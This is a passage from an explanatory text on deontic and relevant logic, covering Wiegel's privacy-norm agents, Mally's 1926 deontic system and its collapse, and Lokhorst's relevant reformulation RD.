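Wiegel and colleagues concluded that all the moral concepts the case required could be put into working code. The individual plans were simple, and their conditions usually had between one and four variables. But even with software support, the team found it hard to keep track of the connections between plans once there were several agents. Adding more agents became fairly easy when the basic mechanisms were in place. Treating information as an agent gave more control over where it went, but required more messages and longer processing times. The team's observations from building the system make it credible that such a system can be built, but they include no comparison with an ordinary access-control system, so we don't know whether the design protects patients any better.

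Wiegel acknowledges that in the basic version of the code an agent cannot choose to ignore an obligation. An obligation to inform is then a hard constraint, although deontic logic was meant to express a soft one. In an extended version, several plans can apply to the same event, and the agent picks one by the order in which they appear, by a ranking, or by explicit reasoning about the situation. In the worked example, however, the plan for explicit reasoning was empty.

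The logic could also have done something for the designers that the code does not. Two of the norms that Wiegel writes out in DEAL are that every physician must inform a patient of any fact about that patient, and that no physician may give health information about a patient to anyone without the patient's consent. Suppose John has not consented to anything. If "anyone" includes John, Helen must inform him and must not inform him:

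O[h stit: Kⱼ A] and O¬[h stit: Kⱼ A]

Wiegel's formulas have subscripts for the means of informing, so the clash arises when the means is the same. Axiom D makes the clash a contradiction, so on a classical base one missing consent form makes the whole norm set trivial. Nobody meant to keep John's diagnosis from John, and the fix is to exclude the patient from "anyone". In the running system, the general rule is that people always have access to data about themselves. The JACK agents draw no conclusions from formulas, so they could not detect the clash or be affected by it, but a theorem prover could have detected it.

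Wiegel did not use one, partly because JACK could not execute modal formulas. He also cites Halpern's result that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable or valid is PSPACE-complete for common modal logics, which makes a fast general method unlikely. He agrees with Halpern that logic helps designers reason about robots, but that it is less clear whether robots should reason in it themselves. One of the propositions printed with the thesis is that combined modal logics are excellent for modelling moral behaviour and "of little use in implementing" it. Wiegel had tried to implement it, with Lokhorst as his adviser, so his view counts against the more confident hopes of 2002. But it concerns agents that must act in real time, and a designer who checks a rulebook before anyone uses it can wait for a proof.

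### Knowing everything that follows

Standard epistemic logic has counterparts of SDL's axiom K and its rule of necessitation. An agent who knows that A ⊃ B and knows that A also knows that B, and every agent knows every theorem. So whenever B follows from A, any agent who knows A also knows B. Logicians call this property logical omniscience, and people and programs with limited time obviously lack it.

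The idealisation can be useful for privacy norms. Suppose the insurer's clerk is forbidden to learn that John has diabetes, but sees his surcharge and knows from the table that only diabetics pay it. The clerk might never infer the diagnosis, but a cautious designer should still treat it as disclosed, as classical K does. One can then read Kₐ A as "a has information from which A follows" and accept the axioms.

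That reply fails for the duty to inform. If John gets a sheet of laboratory values and a leaflet that together imply his diagnosis, he "knows" it in this sense, and Helen has done her duty without telling him. On this reading, the formula K counts whatever a person could work out as known, which makes the secrecy norm suitably strict but the duty to inform too easy to satisfy. DEAL needs at least two knowledge operators, perhaps one for what a person could work out and one for what the person has taken in.

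Wiegel's agents avoid omniscience because they store facts and do not derive their consequences. In some of his tables a fact may be true, false or unknown. He prefers this partly because moral agents are not omniscient. But such an agent may miss even the most obvious consequences of the facts it stores, and the epistemic axioms no longer describe it. A relevant base would be a compromise. Knowing A would no longer be enough for knowing B if the two share no variable, but an agent would still know all the relevant consequences of A, even those that take a hundred steps to derive.

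### Where the norms come from

The other objection is that a formal language contains no morality. DEAL can express the norm that Peter needs John's consent as easily as the norm that he doesn't. Wiegel takes the rights and duties in his matrix from need and custom, without asking whether they are justified. The logic also can't determine whether a case falls under a norm. In the thesis, he asks how an agent can recognize that hitting someone falls under a rule against hurting people. He answers, provisionally, that the designer must classify the possible acts and their consequences in advance, within a narrow field of application.

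Van den Hoven and Lokhorst claim that formalising a moral view makes it clearer, not that logic can supply the norms. The ambiguity of "right" and the clash over John's diagnosis support this claim. Wiegel adds an example from programming. When he tried to implement commands of the form "thou shalt not", he found that they only seem to be about actions. To obey "do not harm", an agent would need a list of every harmful act, which nobody can write. A list of harmful outcomes is easier to write, but the agent must then predict what its plans will lead to. This is an argument for using stit, which identifies an act by its result, rather than operators on named actions.

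Critics may also find such systems too mechanical for moral life, in which a white lie is sometimes kinder than the truth. Wiegel replies that ethicists haven't specified these exceptions precisely enough to implement, and that somewhat stricter conduct is not necessarily worse. The second point is reasonable for medical files, where most unauthorised exceptions are leaks. In making the first, Wiegel assumes without argument that the exceptions have a precise form that somebody will eventually find.

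Van den Hoven and Lokhorst go too far in one place, where they endorse a hope from a Dutch data protection report that the laws of mathematics, rather than "the laws of men", might guarantee privacy. A proof guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the norms someone entered, so if the hospital's rule on consent is bad, the agents will apply it consistently to every patient.

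## Relevant implication

The axioms of SDL and the privacy norms in DEAL both use material implication. Relevant logics replace it with an implication, written →, that requires a connection between antecedent and consequent. In *Relevant Logic*, Read (1988) dates these logics to the early 1960s, when Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap extended ideas of Wilhelm Ackermann, Alonzo Church and others.

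### What relevance logicians reject

Relevance logicians object to these classical theorems, among others:

| Classical theorem | Everyday instance |
|---|---|
| A ⊃ (B ⊃ A) | Ann returned her book. So if the library burnt down the night before, she returned her book. |
| ¬A ⊃ (A ⊃ B) | Bob has never borrowed a book. So if he has borrowed one, he owes a million dollars. |
| (A ∧ ¬A) ⊃ B | If John's record has leaked and has not leaked, the hospital car park is full. |

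A classical logician can call the paradoxes of material implication odd but harmless. Read offers an argument in which material implication seems to lead from truth to falsity. In his example, Roy claims that John was in Edinburgh on a certain day, and Crispin denies it.

1. If John was in Edinburgh, Roy was right.
2. It is not the case that if Crispin was right, so was Roy.
3. Therefore, if John was in Edinburgh, Crispin was right.

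The two men contradict each other, so the premises seem true and the conclusion false. But the argument is valid when "if" is read as ⊃. A material conditional is false only when its first half is true, so premise 2 implies that Crispin was right. Every proposition then materially implies that he was right.

The usual defence, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, distinguishes what is true from what a speaker may properly assert. On this view, premise 2 is false if John was in Edinburgh, and the conclusion is true if he was not, though asserting it would be misleading. Read replies that only whole utterances are assertible, so the defence fails when conditionals are parts of longer sentences. For example, joining the conditional that premise 2 denies to the conclusion with "or" gives a classical tautology, but it still sounds wrong, and the natural explanation is that both halves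 are false.

Read admits that the literature on assertibility is enormous, and one example will not end the debate. But Grice's distinction between truth and assertibility is little help with a rulebook, because a theorem prover can derive any conditional that follows from the rules, including those no sensible person would assert.

The American logician C. I. Lewis tried a stricter connective, on which A implies B only if A ⊃ B is necessarily true. His strict implication avoids the first two theorems in the table but not the third, because a contradiction is false in every possible world. Strict implication also makes every proposition imply that if Bob owes $2, then Bob owes $2.

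### Variable sharing

A logic has the variable-sharing property if A → B is a theorem only when A and B have a propositional variable in common. Neither (p ∧ ¬p) → q nor p → (q → q) is a theorem of such a logic.

Anderson and Belnap proposed variable sharing as a necessary condition for relevance. In propositional logic, only the variables in a formula stand for subject matter. If p is about John's record and q is about the car park, nothing in the form of (p ∧ ¬p) → q connects the two.

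Variable sharing is not usually thought to be sufficient, because a formula can pass the test and still cause trouble in combination with others. A → (B → A) passes, since A occurs on both sides, but it leads to a failure:

1. p → p is a theorem.
2. (p → p) → (q → (p → p)) is an instance of A → (B → A).
3. By modus ponens, q → (p → p) is a theorem, and its two halves share no variable.

Standefer, in *Variable-sharing as relevance*, suggests that variable sharing is enough to make a logic relevant if the logic also permits modus ponens and the step from A and B to A ∧ B. Many logics meet this definition, including one with no theorems, and none of them is the strongest. The definition applies to whole logics rather than to single axioms, which is sensible because an axiom's effect depends on the others. For example, adding the "mingle" axiom, A → (A → A), to the relevant logic R destroys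 variable sharing, but adding it to the weaker logic T does not.

Anderson and Belnap also explained relevance in terms of proof, requiring that a proof of A → B use A to derive B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* describes their method, in which each assumption gets a number and each later line carries the numbers of the assumptions used to derive it. Suppose we try to prove A → (B → A) by assuming A, with the number 1, and B, with the number 2. To conclude B → A, we need a line with A that carries the number 2, but A carries only 1.

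The rules allow ∧ to join two lines only if they carry the same numbers. This prevents a proof from getting round the restriction by forming A ∧ B, which would carry both numbers, and then extracting A again. (A ∧ B) → A is easy to prove, because A ∧ B is a single assumption and the proof uses it. The two formulas are equivalent in classical logic.

### The axioms of R

R is the best-known relevant logic. Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, gives these axioms:

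| Group | Name | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | Self-implication | A → A |
| | Prefixing | (A → B) → ((C → A) → (C → B)) |
| | Permutation | (A → (B → C)) → (B → (A → C)) |
| | Contraction | (A → (A → B)) → (A → B) |
| And | Elimination | (A ∧ B) → A and (A ∧ B) → B |
| | Introduction | ((A → B) ∧ (A → C)) → (A → (B ∧ C)) |
| Or | Introduction | A → (A ∨ B) and B → (A ∨ B) |
| | Elimination | ((A → C) ∧ (B → C)) → ((A ∨ B) → C) |
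| And with or | Distribution | (A ∧ (B ∨ C)) → ((A ∧ B) ∨ C) |
| Negation | Double negation | ¬¬A → A |
| | Contraposition | (A → ¬B) → (B → ¬A) |

The two rules are modus ponens, now for →, and adjunction, which leads from A and B to A ∧ B.

Every axiom of R is a classical tautology if → is read as ⊃. Adding the single axiom A → (B → A) to R gives classical logic.

Simplification, (A ∧ B) → A, and addition, A → (A ∨ B), are theorems of R and of the weaker relevant logics RW and B, although people sometimes expect a relevant logic to reject them. For example, "Ann returned her book" relevantly implies "Ann returned her book or burnt it", even though burning appears only in the second sentence. The second half of an implication may introduce new subject matter as long as it still has something in common with the first.

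Permutation allows the conditions in a nested conditional to swap places. "If Ann is a member, then if she has a card, she may borrow" implies "If Ann has a card, then if she is a member, she may borrow." Applying permutation to (A → B) → (A → B), an instance of self-implication, gives A → ((A → B) → B).

Contraction makes two uses of an assumption as good as one. In R, its main work is to turn modus ponens into a theorem, (A ∧ (A → B)) → B. Let C be short for A ∧ (A → B):

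1. C → A and C → (A → B), by the axioms for "and".
2. C → (C → B). Since C implies A, C can take the place of A in A → B.
3. C → B, by contraction.

Step 2 uses C twice, once as the source of A and once as the source of A → B.

### RW and B

RW is R without contraction. One reason to drop contraction is Curry's paradox, which concerns a sentence C that is equivalent to C → A, where A can be any proposition:

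1. C → (C → A), by the equivalence.
2. C → A, by contraction.
3. C, by the equivalence again.
4. A, by modus ponens.

Unrestricted set theory can construct a Curry sentence, so it proves everything over R. Some weaker logics avoid this, and many are also decidable, unlike R. Decidability may matter more for norm sets, since few hospital rulebooks contain a Curry sentence.

The lack of contraction is also why the law of excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A, is not a theorem of RW. In both R and RW, ¬(A ∨ ¬A) implies ¬A, and ¬A implies A ∨ ¬A, so the negation of excluded middle implies excluded middle. Deriving excluded middle from this requires the principle (B → ¬B) → ¬B, whose proof uses contraction.

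The system B (for "basic") is weaker still. As Standefer presents it in his work on deontic logic, it has self-implication, double negation and the usual principles for "and" and "or". Prefixing, suffixing and contraposition are only rules of inference in B, and they apply to theorems, much as necessitation does in SDL. Suffixing leads from A → B to (B → C) → (A → C). By contraposition, if A → ¬B is a theorem, so is B → ¬A, but the system lacks the law (A → ¬B) → (B → ¬A).

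The weakness of RW and B has a practical consequence that is easy to miss. Standefer counts a set of formulas as a theory of a logic if it meets two conditions:

- If the set contains A, and A → B is a theorem of the logic, the set contains B.
- If the set contains A and B, it contains A ∧ B.

Suppose a library records the rule "if Ann's book is late, she owes $2" and the fact that the book is late. Any theory over R that contains both also contains "Ann owes $2", because (A ∧ (A → B)) → B is a theorem of R. That formula is not a theorem of RW or B, so a theory over either logic may contain the rule and the fact without the debt. To guarantee the debt in RW or B, one must also require that theories be closed under modus ponens.

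### Refuting formulas with RM3

To show that a formula is a theorem of R, one proves it from the axioms. Failing to find a proof shows nothing, so logicians use tables of values to establish that no proof exists. RM3 has three values, 1, 0 and −1. A formula holds if its value is 1 or 0 and fails if its value is −1. Negation reverses the sign, A ∧ B takes the smaller of the two values, and A ∨ B takes the larger. If A has the value a and B the value b, then A → B has the value max(−a, b) when a ≤ b, and min(−a, b) otherwise. This gives the following values for A → B:

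| | b = 1 | b = 0 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| a = 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a = −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An implication fails exactly when its second half has a lower value than its first. If a proposition has the value 0, both it and its negation hold.

The axioms of R hold whatever values their letters take, and modus ponens and adjunction lead only from formulas that hold to others that hold. So every theorem of R always holds in RM3, and one failure is enough to show that a formula is not a theorem of R. With → in place of ⊃, all three classical theorems fail:

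| Formula | Values | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| (p ∧ ¬p) → q | p = 0, q = −1 | p ∧ ¬p is 0, and 0 → −1 is −1 |
| ¬p → (p → q) | p = 0, q = −1 | p → q is −1 and ¬p is 0, and 0 → −1 is −1 |
| p → (q → p) | p = 0, q = 1 | q → p is 1 → 0, which is −1, and 0 → −1 is −1 |

The values p = 0 and q = −1 also show that R is paraconsistent. Under these values, p, ¬p and every theorem of R hold, but q fails. Neither rule leads from formulas that hold to one that fails, so q cannot be derived from p and ¬p. Brady (2008) uses the same kind of argument to show that a family of weaker relevant logics is paraconsistent, since RM3 contains them.

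RM3 can only be used to show that a formula is not a theorem of R, because a formula that always holds in RM3 may not be a theorem of R. RM3 is also not a relevant logic. For example, (p ∧ ¬p) → (q ∨ ¬q) always holds in RM3 because the antecedent's value is never above 0 and the consequent's is never below 0, but the two share no variable.

### Models with three-place relations

A formula is valid in the possible-worlds models of R if and only if it is a theorem of R. Richard Routley and Robert K. Meyer developed these models in the early 1970s. Their models have points instead of ordinary worlds, and we can think of a point as a body of information, such as a database. A point may be *incomplete*, with neither A nor ¬A true at it, or *inconsistent*, with both true at it.

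Negation therefore needs a new definition, which Routley and Val Routley gave with the star operation. Every point x has a partner x*, whose own partner is x again. ¬A is true at x if and only if A is not true at x*. Take a database x in which one clerk has entered r, "Ann has returned her book", and another has entered ¬r:

1. Since ¬r is true at x, r is not true at x*.
2. Since r is true at x, which is the partner of x*, ¬r is not true at x*.

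So x is inconsistent about Ann's book, and x* is incomplete about it. The logician J. Michael Dunn reads x* as the most informative point compatible with x. This fits the example, because a point compatible with both entries can't contain either of them. If x is its own partner, negation at x works classically.

Relevant implication is defined using a relation between three points. A → B is true at x if and only if, whenever the relation links x and y to z and A is true at y, B is true at z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several readings of this relation. On Dunn's reading, it holds when z contains the combined information in x and y. On one of Edwin Mares's readings, x contains links, such as laws of nature or conventions, and z contains whatever these links yield when applied to the information in y. For example, suppose x is a library's rulebook and y is its loan records.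 If x contains the rule "if a book is late, the borrower owes $2" and y contains the fact that Ann's book is late, then z contains the fact that Ann owes $2.

Because y and z can be different points, q → q can be false at some x, which is how p → (q → q) fails. But q → q is still a theorem, because validity depends only on a special group of *normal* points. If x is normal and the relation links x and y to z, everything true at y is also true at z. So A → B is valid if and only if no point in any model makes A true without B. If q is not true in the clerks' database, the database is a point where r ∧ ¬r is true without q, so (r ∧ ¬r) → q is not valid.

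Conditions on the relation correspond to axioms. The basic models that Standefer describes yield the system B, and four further conditions yield R. One of them requires that if x and y link to z, then y and x, in that order, also link to z, which validates A → ((A → B) → B). The condition for contraction requires that if x and y link to z, there is a point w such that x and y link to w, and w and y link to z. In the library, this means applying the rules to the loan records and then applying the result to the same records again.

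It is less clear how much these models explain. In *Variable-sharing as relevance*, Standefer points out that logicians can also use them for logics that contain A → (B → A), so the three-place relation does not by itself guarantee relevance. According to Read, the models are useful for proving technical results, but implication gets its meaning from the rules of proof.

### The loss of disjunctive syllogism

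The main cost of relevant logic is disjunctive syllogism, the inference from A ∨ B and ¬A to B. A nurse who knows that a file is in the archive or at the clinic, and finds that it is not in the archive, will look for it at the clinic. The corresponding formula, (¬A ∧ (A ∨ B)) → B, passes the variable-sharing test. But together with simplification and addition, it leads from a contradiction to anything. The argument is usually associated with C. I. Lewis, but Read found it in a work that Alexander Neckam wrote around 1200:

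1. Socrates is a man and Socrates is not a man.
2. Socrates is a man (from 1, by simplification).
3. Socrates is a man or a stone (from 2, by addition).
4. Socrates is not a man (from 1, by simplification).
5. Socrates is a stone (from 3 and 4, by disjunctive syllogism).

To avoid the conclusion, one must give up simplification, addition, disjunctive syllogism or the chaining of inferences. R keeps simplification, addition and chaining, so it must give up disjunctive syllogism. Assigning p = 0 and q = −1 in RM3 confirms that it fails. Both ¬p and p ∨ q then have the value 0, so (¬p ∧ (p ∨ q)) → q has the value of 0 → −1, which is −1.

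Losing disjunctive syllogism also affects rules written with ⊃. A ⊃ B is equivalent to ¬A ∨ B, so inferring B from A and A ⊃ B is a form of disjunctive syllogism. In DEAL, Helen's duty to inform John is written as "if Helen knows, she must see to it that John knows", with ⊃ for "if". On a relevant base, the duty no longer follows from this norm and the fact that Helen knows, so the designer has to rewrite the norm with →. Similarly, if an agent must do one of two things and must not do the first, a duty to do the second may not be derivable.

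Read replies that "or" is ambiguous. In its truth-functional sense, A ∨ B follows from A alone, so addition is valid. In its other sense, "A or B" means "if not A, then B", with a relevant "if", so disjunctive syllogism is valid but addition is not. Step 3 of Neckam's argument is valid only in the truth-functional sense, and step 5 only in the conditional sense. The nurse reasons correctly if she means that the hospital keeps files in only these two places, so that a file missing from the archive must be at the clinic.

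R also retains a restricted form of disjunctive syllogism, in which B is a theorem of R if A and ¬A ∨ B both are. *Adding the Disjunctive Syllogism to Relevant Logics* (Mendez, Robles and Salto, 2011) states this rule, called γ, for theorems only, so it is little use for a norm set, whose rules and facts are not theorems. If designers also allowed it for the contents of a theory, R would gain no new theorems and would still have variable sharing, but every inconsistent theory would become trivial. Variable sharing alone therefore does not make a logic paraconsistent, because it restricts only the logic's theorems, although Øgaard describes it as received wisdom that relevant logics are inherently paraconsistent.

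Burgess (2009), in *Relevance*, objects to calling disjunctive syllogism a fallacy of relevance. Traditionally, such a fallacy is a debating trick, as in his example of a Dr Diafoirus who answers Harvey's theory of the circulation of the blood by saying that Harvey has no licence to practise medicine in Paris. Anderson and Belnap apply the old name to disjunctive syllogism, which they call a mistake "such as only a dog would make", although someone who reasons this way has not changed the subject.

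Some ordinary cases support Burgess and are a problem for Read's account of "or". Suppose a search program prints "yes" if a file is on at least one of two servers. A nurse sees "yes" and then learns that the file is not on the first server. She concludes that it is on the second, and her conclusion is correct if the program's answer and her information are correct. Yet the program's "or" is purely truth-functional, because the program checked each server separately and relied on no connection between them.

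In the chapter *Logic on the Scottish Plan*, Read accepts that when "or" is truth-functional, disjunctive syllogism cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. He denies that this makes the inference valid, because by the same standard a contradiction would entail everything. The remaining disagreement is about what validity is, and examples like the nurse's cannot settle it. In *Reply to Burgess and to Read*, Mortensen claims only that the inference can be reliable within a particular theory without being valid in general.

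Mortensen's position suits databases best, because people may enter contradictory data even though the world is consistent. If one clerk has entered that the file is on the first server and another that it is not, addition yields "the file is on the first server or in Bob's garage", and disjunctive syllogism then yields "the file is in Bob's garage". A designer can reasonably allow disjunctive syllogism for consistent entries, but R provides no way to identify them.

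## Mally's 1926 system under classical and relevant implication

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926, 25 years before von Wright's paper. Mally stated his principles in ordinary language before he formalised them, so logicians can write the same principles with ⊃ and with → and compare the results. Written with ⊃, the principles imply that a proposition is obligatory if and only if it is true, but this does not follow when they are written with the → of the relevant logic R.

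### The five principles

Mally read A ⊃ OB as "A requires B". He also used the constant U for "the unconditionally obligatory". In the table, ≡ means each side implies the other.

| | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | If A requires B, and if B then C, then A requires C | ((A ⊃ OB) ∧ (B ⊃ C)) ⊃ (A ⊃ OC) |
| M2 | If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires B and C | ((A ⊃ OB) ∧ (A ⊃ OC)) ⊃ (A ⊃ O(B ∧ C)) |
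| M3 | A requires B if and only if it is obligatory that if A then B | (A ⊃ OB) ≡ O(A ⊃ B) |
| M4 | The unconditionally obligatory is obligatory | OU |
| M5 | The unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation | ¬(U ⊃ O¬U) |

Mally wrote M4 as "there is a U such that OU". Later logicians corrected it to OU because he treats U as a constant everywhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic*, revised in 2026, gives his reasons for the principles. He thought M2 distinguished willing from wishing, since someone may wish for A and for B without wishing for both together. He added M4 because M1 to M3 state only what ought to be the case if something else ought to be, and M5 to exclude contradictory norms.

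M1 and M3 are harder to accept. Suppose John ought to go to jail if he has stolen, and he is so ill that he will die if he goes to jail. By M1, John ought to die if he has stolen. M3 equates an "ought" that governs a whole conditional with one that governs only its second half, but the hospital's norms on breach notices depend on the difference between the two.

### How the classical system collapses

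The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1939 that A ≡ OA is a theorem of Mally's system. The proof needs a principle that lets O pass across an implication, which we can call *transfer*:

(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (OA ⊃ OB)

One instance of M1 is ((OA ⊃ OA) ∧ (A ⊃ B)) ⊃ (OA ⊃ OB). Classical logic lets us drop the tautology OA ⊃ OA, which leaves transfer, (A ⊃ B) ⊃ (OA ⊃ OB). This step relies on the theorem A ⊃ (B ⊃ A), by which every proposition implies any tautology.

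The proof that A implies OA is short. The last column shows where it uses a paradox of material implication.

| Step | Reason | Paradox used |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A | Assumption | |
| 2. U ⊃ A | From 1 | A ⊃ (B ⊃ A) |
| 3. OU ⊃ OA | From 2, by transfer | |
| 4. OA | From 3 and M4 | |

To prove that OA implies A, suppose that OA is true and A is false:

| Step | Reason | Paradox used |
|---|---|---|
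| 1. OA and ¬A | Assumption | |
| 2. A ⊃ ¬U | From ¬A | ¬A ⊃ (A ⊃ B) |
| 3. OA ⊃ O¬U | From 2, by transfer | |
| 4. O¬U | From OA and 3 | |
| 5. U ⊃ O¬U | From 4 | A ⊃ (B ⊃ A) |
| 6. Contradiction | From 5 and M5 | |

So if OA is true, A can't be false. In the library, if Ann's book is late, it ought to be late, and if she ought to return it, she has returned it. Every soft constraint becomes a hard one, and a database that records a breach is inconsistent. Menger concluded that the operator O is superfluous, because one can insert or delete it anywhere in a formula.

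M5 causes trouble even on its own. The negation of a material conditional implies its antecedent, as in Read's argument about Roy and Crispin, so M5 implies that U is true. Replacing M5 with the apparently weaker ¬O¬U does not help. M1 and M4 yield A ⊃ OA, and therefore ¬U ⊃ O¬U, so ¬O¬U also implies that U is true.

Mally never wrote down A ≡ OA, but he derived U ≡ t, where t is an arbitrary tautology. He called this his most surprising result because it seemed to identify what ought to be with what is. He defended the system anyway, as a theory of "correct willing", or willing in accordance with the facts.

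### The same principles over R

In *Ernst Mally's Deontik (1926)*, Lokhorst (1999) replaced every ⊃ in the five principles with → and added the revised principles to R. He called the resulting system RD, for "Relevant Deontik".

Transfer is still a theorem of RD, although the classical proof of it no longer works. Lokhorst and Goble (2004), in *Mally's Deontic Logic*, derive it with the help of M3:

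1. A → ((A → B) → B) is a theorem of R.
2. By M1, OA → O((A → B) → B).
3. By M3, OA → ((A → B) → OB).
4. By permutation, (A → B) → (OA → OB).

Under relevant implication, the proof of A → OA fails at the step from A to U → A. Transfer and M4 still yield (U → A) → OA, so whatever U relevantly implies is obligatory. If U is the content of the library's rulebook, the return of Ann's book is obligatory because it follows from the rulebook. That her book is late does not follow from the rulebook merely because it is true. The proof of OA → A also fails, because it relies on the steps from ¬A to A → ¬U and from O¬U to U → O¬U.

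To rule out other proofs, Lokhorst and Goble use tables of values like the one for RM3. A computer program, John Slaney's MaGIC, found a suitable table with six values, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mally's Deontic Logic*. A formula holds if its value is 1, 3 or 5, and every theorem of RD always holds. U has the value 2, and OA has the same value as U → A. The two halves of Menger's theorem then have these values:

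| A | OA | A → OA | OA → A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A → OA fails when A is 1, and OA → A fails when A is 2, so neither is a theorem of RD. A proposition with the value 1 holds without being obligatory, like the lateness of Ann's book. A proposition with the value 2 is obligatory but does not hold, like an unfulfilled duty. U itself has the value 2, so M5 no longer implies that U is true.

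RD does not imply the collapse, but is consistent with it. Lokhorst proved that deleting every O from a theorem of RD and replacing U with p → p always gives a theorem of R. All five principles therefore hold when OA is read as simply A. The same change turns OA → (U → A) into A → ((p → p) → A), which is not a theorem of R, so OA → (U → A) is not a theorem of RD. Lokhorst added it as a sixth axiom and called the stronger system RD*. In RD*, OA is equivalent to U → A, which is how Anderson defined obligation in his own relevant system.

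### Counting Mally's theorems

Mally discussed 35 theorems of his system and called 13 of them *befremdlich*, "strange" or "surprising". Lokhorst assumed that Mally found the other 22 plausible, and used these verdicts to score each system. A system gets one point for each plausible formula it proves and one for each strange formula it does not prove. The classical system proves all 35, so it scores 22. Lokhorst gave RD 25 points because it proves 13 of the plausible formulas and avoids 12 of the strange ones. He gave RD* 27 points.

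Some examples, with → for ⊃:

| Formula | Mally's verdict | Theorem of RD? |
|---|---|---|
| (OA ∧ (A → B)) → OB | plausible | yes |
| OOA → OA | plausible | yes |
| A → OA | plausible | no |
| Ot | strange | no |
| U ↔ t | strange | no |
| ¬U → O¬t | strange | yes |

The score of 25 is too low. In 1999 Lokhorst wrote that OOA → OA and (U → OA) → OA did not seem to be derivable in RD, and gave the points for them only to RD*. Lokhorst and Goble prove both. The proof of OOA → OA starts from O(OA → A), which is not a theorem of SDL (with ⊃) but follows here from OA → OA by M3:

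1. O(OA → A) and O(OOA → OA) are both instances of this theorem.
2. By aggregation, O((OA → A) ∧ (OOA → OA)).
3. The two implications chain together, so by transfer O(OOA → A).
4. By M3, OOA → OA.

The second formula follows because (U → OA) → OOA is an instance of (U → A) → OA. Lokhorst acknowledged in 2006 that he had missed that OOA → OA was a theorem. With the two extra points, RD scores 27, the same as RD*.

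Lokhorst and Goble also changed the translations and counted 36 numbered theorems, because Mally used the number 23 twice. They found 12 mismatches between RD and Mally's verdicts, so RD scores 24 out of 36. Their underivability proofs also cover RD*, which therefore has the same score.

| Count | Classical system | RD | RD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, out of 35 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
| 1999, with the two missed theorems | 22 | 27 | 27 |
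| 2004, out of 36 | 23 | 24 | 24 |

Four theorems account for the smaller lead. Two of them equate A ⊃ B with ¬A ∨ B in various contexts. In 1999 Lokhorst translated "or" in these theorems with a connective defined by →, so that "¬A or B" meant A → B and the equivalences held. They fail with the ordinary ∨. The other two contain the phrase "for every state of affairs". One of these is Mally's theorem that every state of affairs requires U. Lokhorst had translated it as t → OU, taking t in R as the conjunction of all truths. On the stricter translation it is A → OU for any A, so Ann's borrowing a book would relevantly imply OU. RD loses a point for not proving this, but a relevant logician would not want it to.

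Mally's verdicts are also a poor standard. He found Ot strange because he read it as "the facts ought to be the case". That sentence is A ⊃ OA, which he accepted without surprise when he wrote it as "A requires A". RD therefore loses a point for avoiding half of the collapse. It loses two more on formulas that lead to A → OA, including (A → B) → (A → OB). The only strange formula that RD proves, ¬U → O¬t, is quite sensible if t is the conjunction of all truths. It then means that if what is unconditionally obligatory is not the case, something that is true ought to be false.

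Lokhorst and Goble add that Mally's surprise had nothing to do with relevance. He was surprised mostly because he read more into his theorems than they meant, whereas RD lacks the strange theorems because their proofs rely on irrelevant implications. A lead of one point, or even five, is therefore weak evidence that relevant implication captures what he had in mind, though the score does show that most of the theorems he found plausible do not depend on the collapse. The proof that neither half of A ↔ OA is a theorem of RD is much better evidence for the change of logic, and it does not depend on anyone's verdicts.

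### Other ways to avoid the collapse

Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen had suggested strict implication as a remedy, but Lokhorst and Goble reply that the usual systems of strict implication still yield A → OA. By M3, O(OA → A) is a theorem. In these systems every proposition, including OA → A, strictly implies A → A, so transfer gives O(A → A), and M3 then gives A → OA. The argument fails in R because (q → p) → (p → p) is not a theorem, even though its antecedent and consequent share a variable. In RM3 this formula fails when p is 0 and q is −1.

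Intuitionistic logic, which rejects the law of excluded middle, blocks only the proof of OA → A. It keeps both paradoxes of material implication but not the step from ¬¬A to A, so deriving a contradiction from OA and ¬A shows only that OA implies ¬¬A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intuitionistic version of Mally's system proves all but one of his numbered theorems. But in that version OA is equivalent to ¬¬A, A → OA is still a theorem, and whatever is permitted is obligatory.

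Another option is to keep classical logic and change Mally's principles. Lokhorst and Goble define "A requires B" as O(A ⊃ B) instead of A ⊃ OB, and restrict M1 to cases where B ⊃ C is a theorem. The resulting system is SDL with the additional axiom OU, and A ≡ OA is not a theorem of it. It disagrees with Mally in 20 places, more than RD does, and three of these concern his own axioms. Ten strange theorems remain, but they are harmless without the original M1. For example, Ot now means only that tautologies are obligatory, and no longer leads to A ⊃ OA. The restriction also avoids the sick thief problem, because it is not a theorem that John will die if he goes to jail.

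RD has no such restriction. If John's illness makes "if he goes to jail, he will die" a true relevant implication, it still follows that he ought to die if he has stolen. Requiring relevance does not exclude this implication, because the connection between jail and death is real in his case. RD also keeps M3, and with it the equivalence of A → OB and O(A → B).

In 1999 Lokhorst concluded that Mally's reliance on classical logic had led him into trouble. The classical repair shows that this is only part of the explanation, because the collapse depends on both the paradoxes of material implication and Mally's unrestricted M1. Lokhorst did not recommend RD as a replacement. He wrote, "We do not wish to defend any of the systems", and cited objections that Robert McArthur had raised in 1981 against Anderson's relevant deontic logic.

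## Anderson's definition of obligation by its violation

Alan Ross Anderson defined obligation in terms of violation. He added a constant V, "there is a violation", to the language and defined OA, "it ought to be that A", as "if not A, then V". On this definition, "Ann ought to return her book" means that if she does not return it, there is a violation. The logic of "if" then determines what obligations imply.

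Anderson used strict implication in a 1956 technical report for the US Office of Naval Research and a 1958 article in *Mind*, then relevant implication in *Some Nasty Problems in the Formal Logic of Ethics*, published in *Noûs* in 1967. Lokhorst and Goble note that Anderson credited the equivalence to Herbert Bohnert, who proposed it in 1945, and that Menger had a counterpart of it in his 1939 paper criticising Mally.

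### Three meanings of "if"

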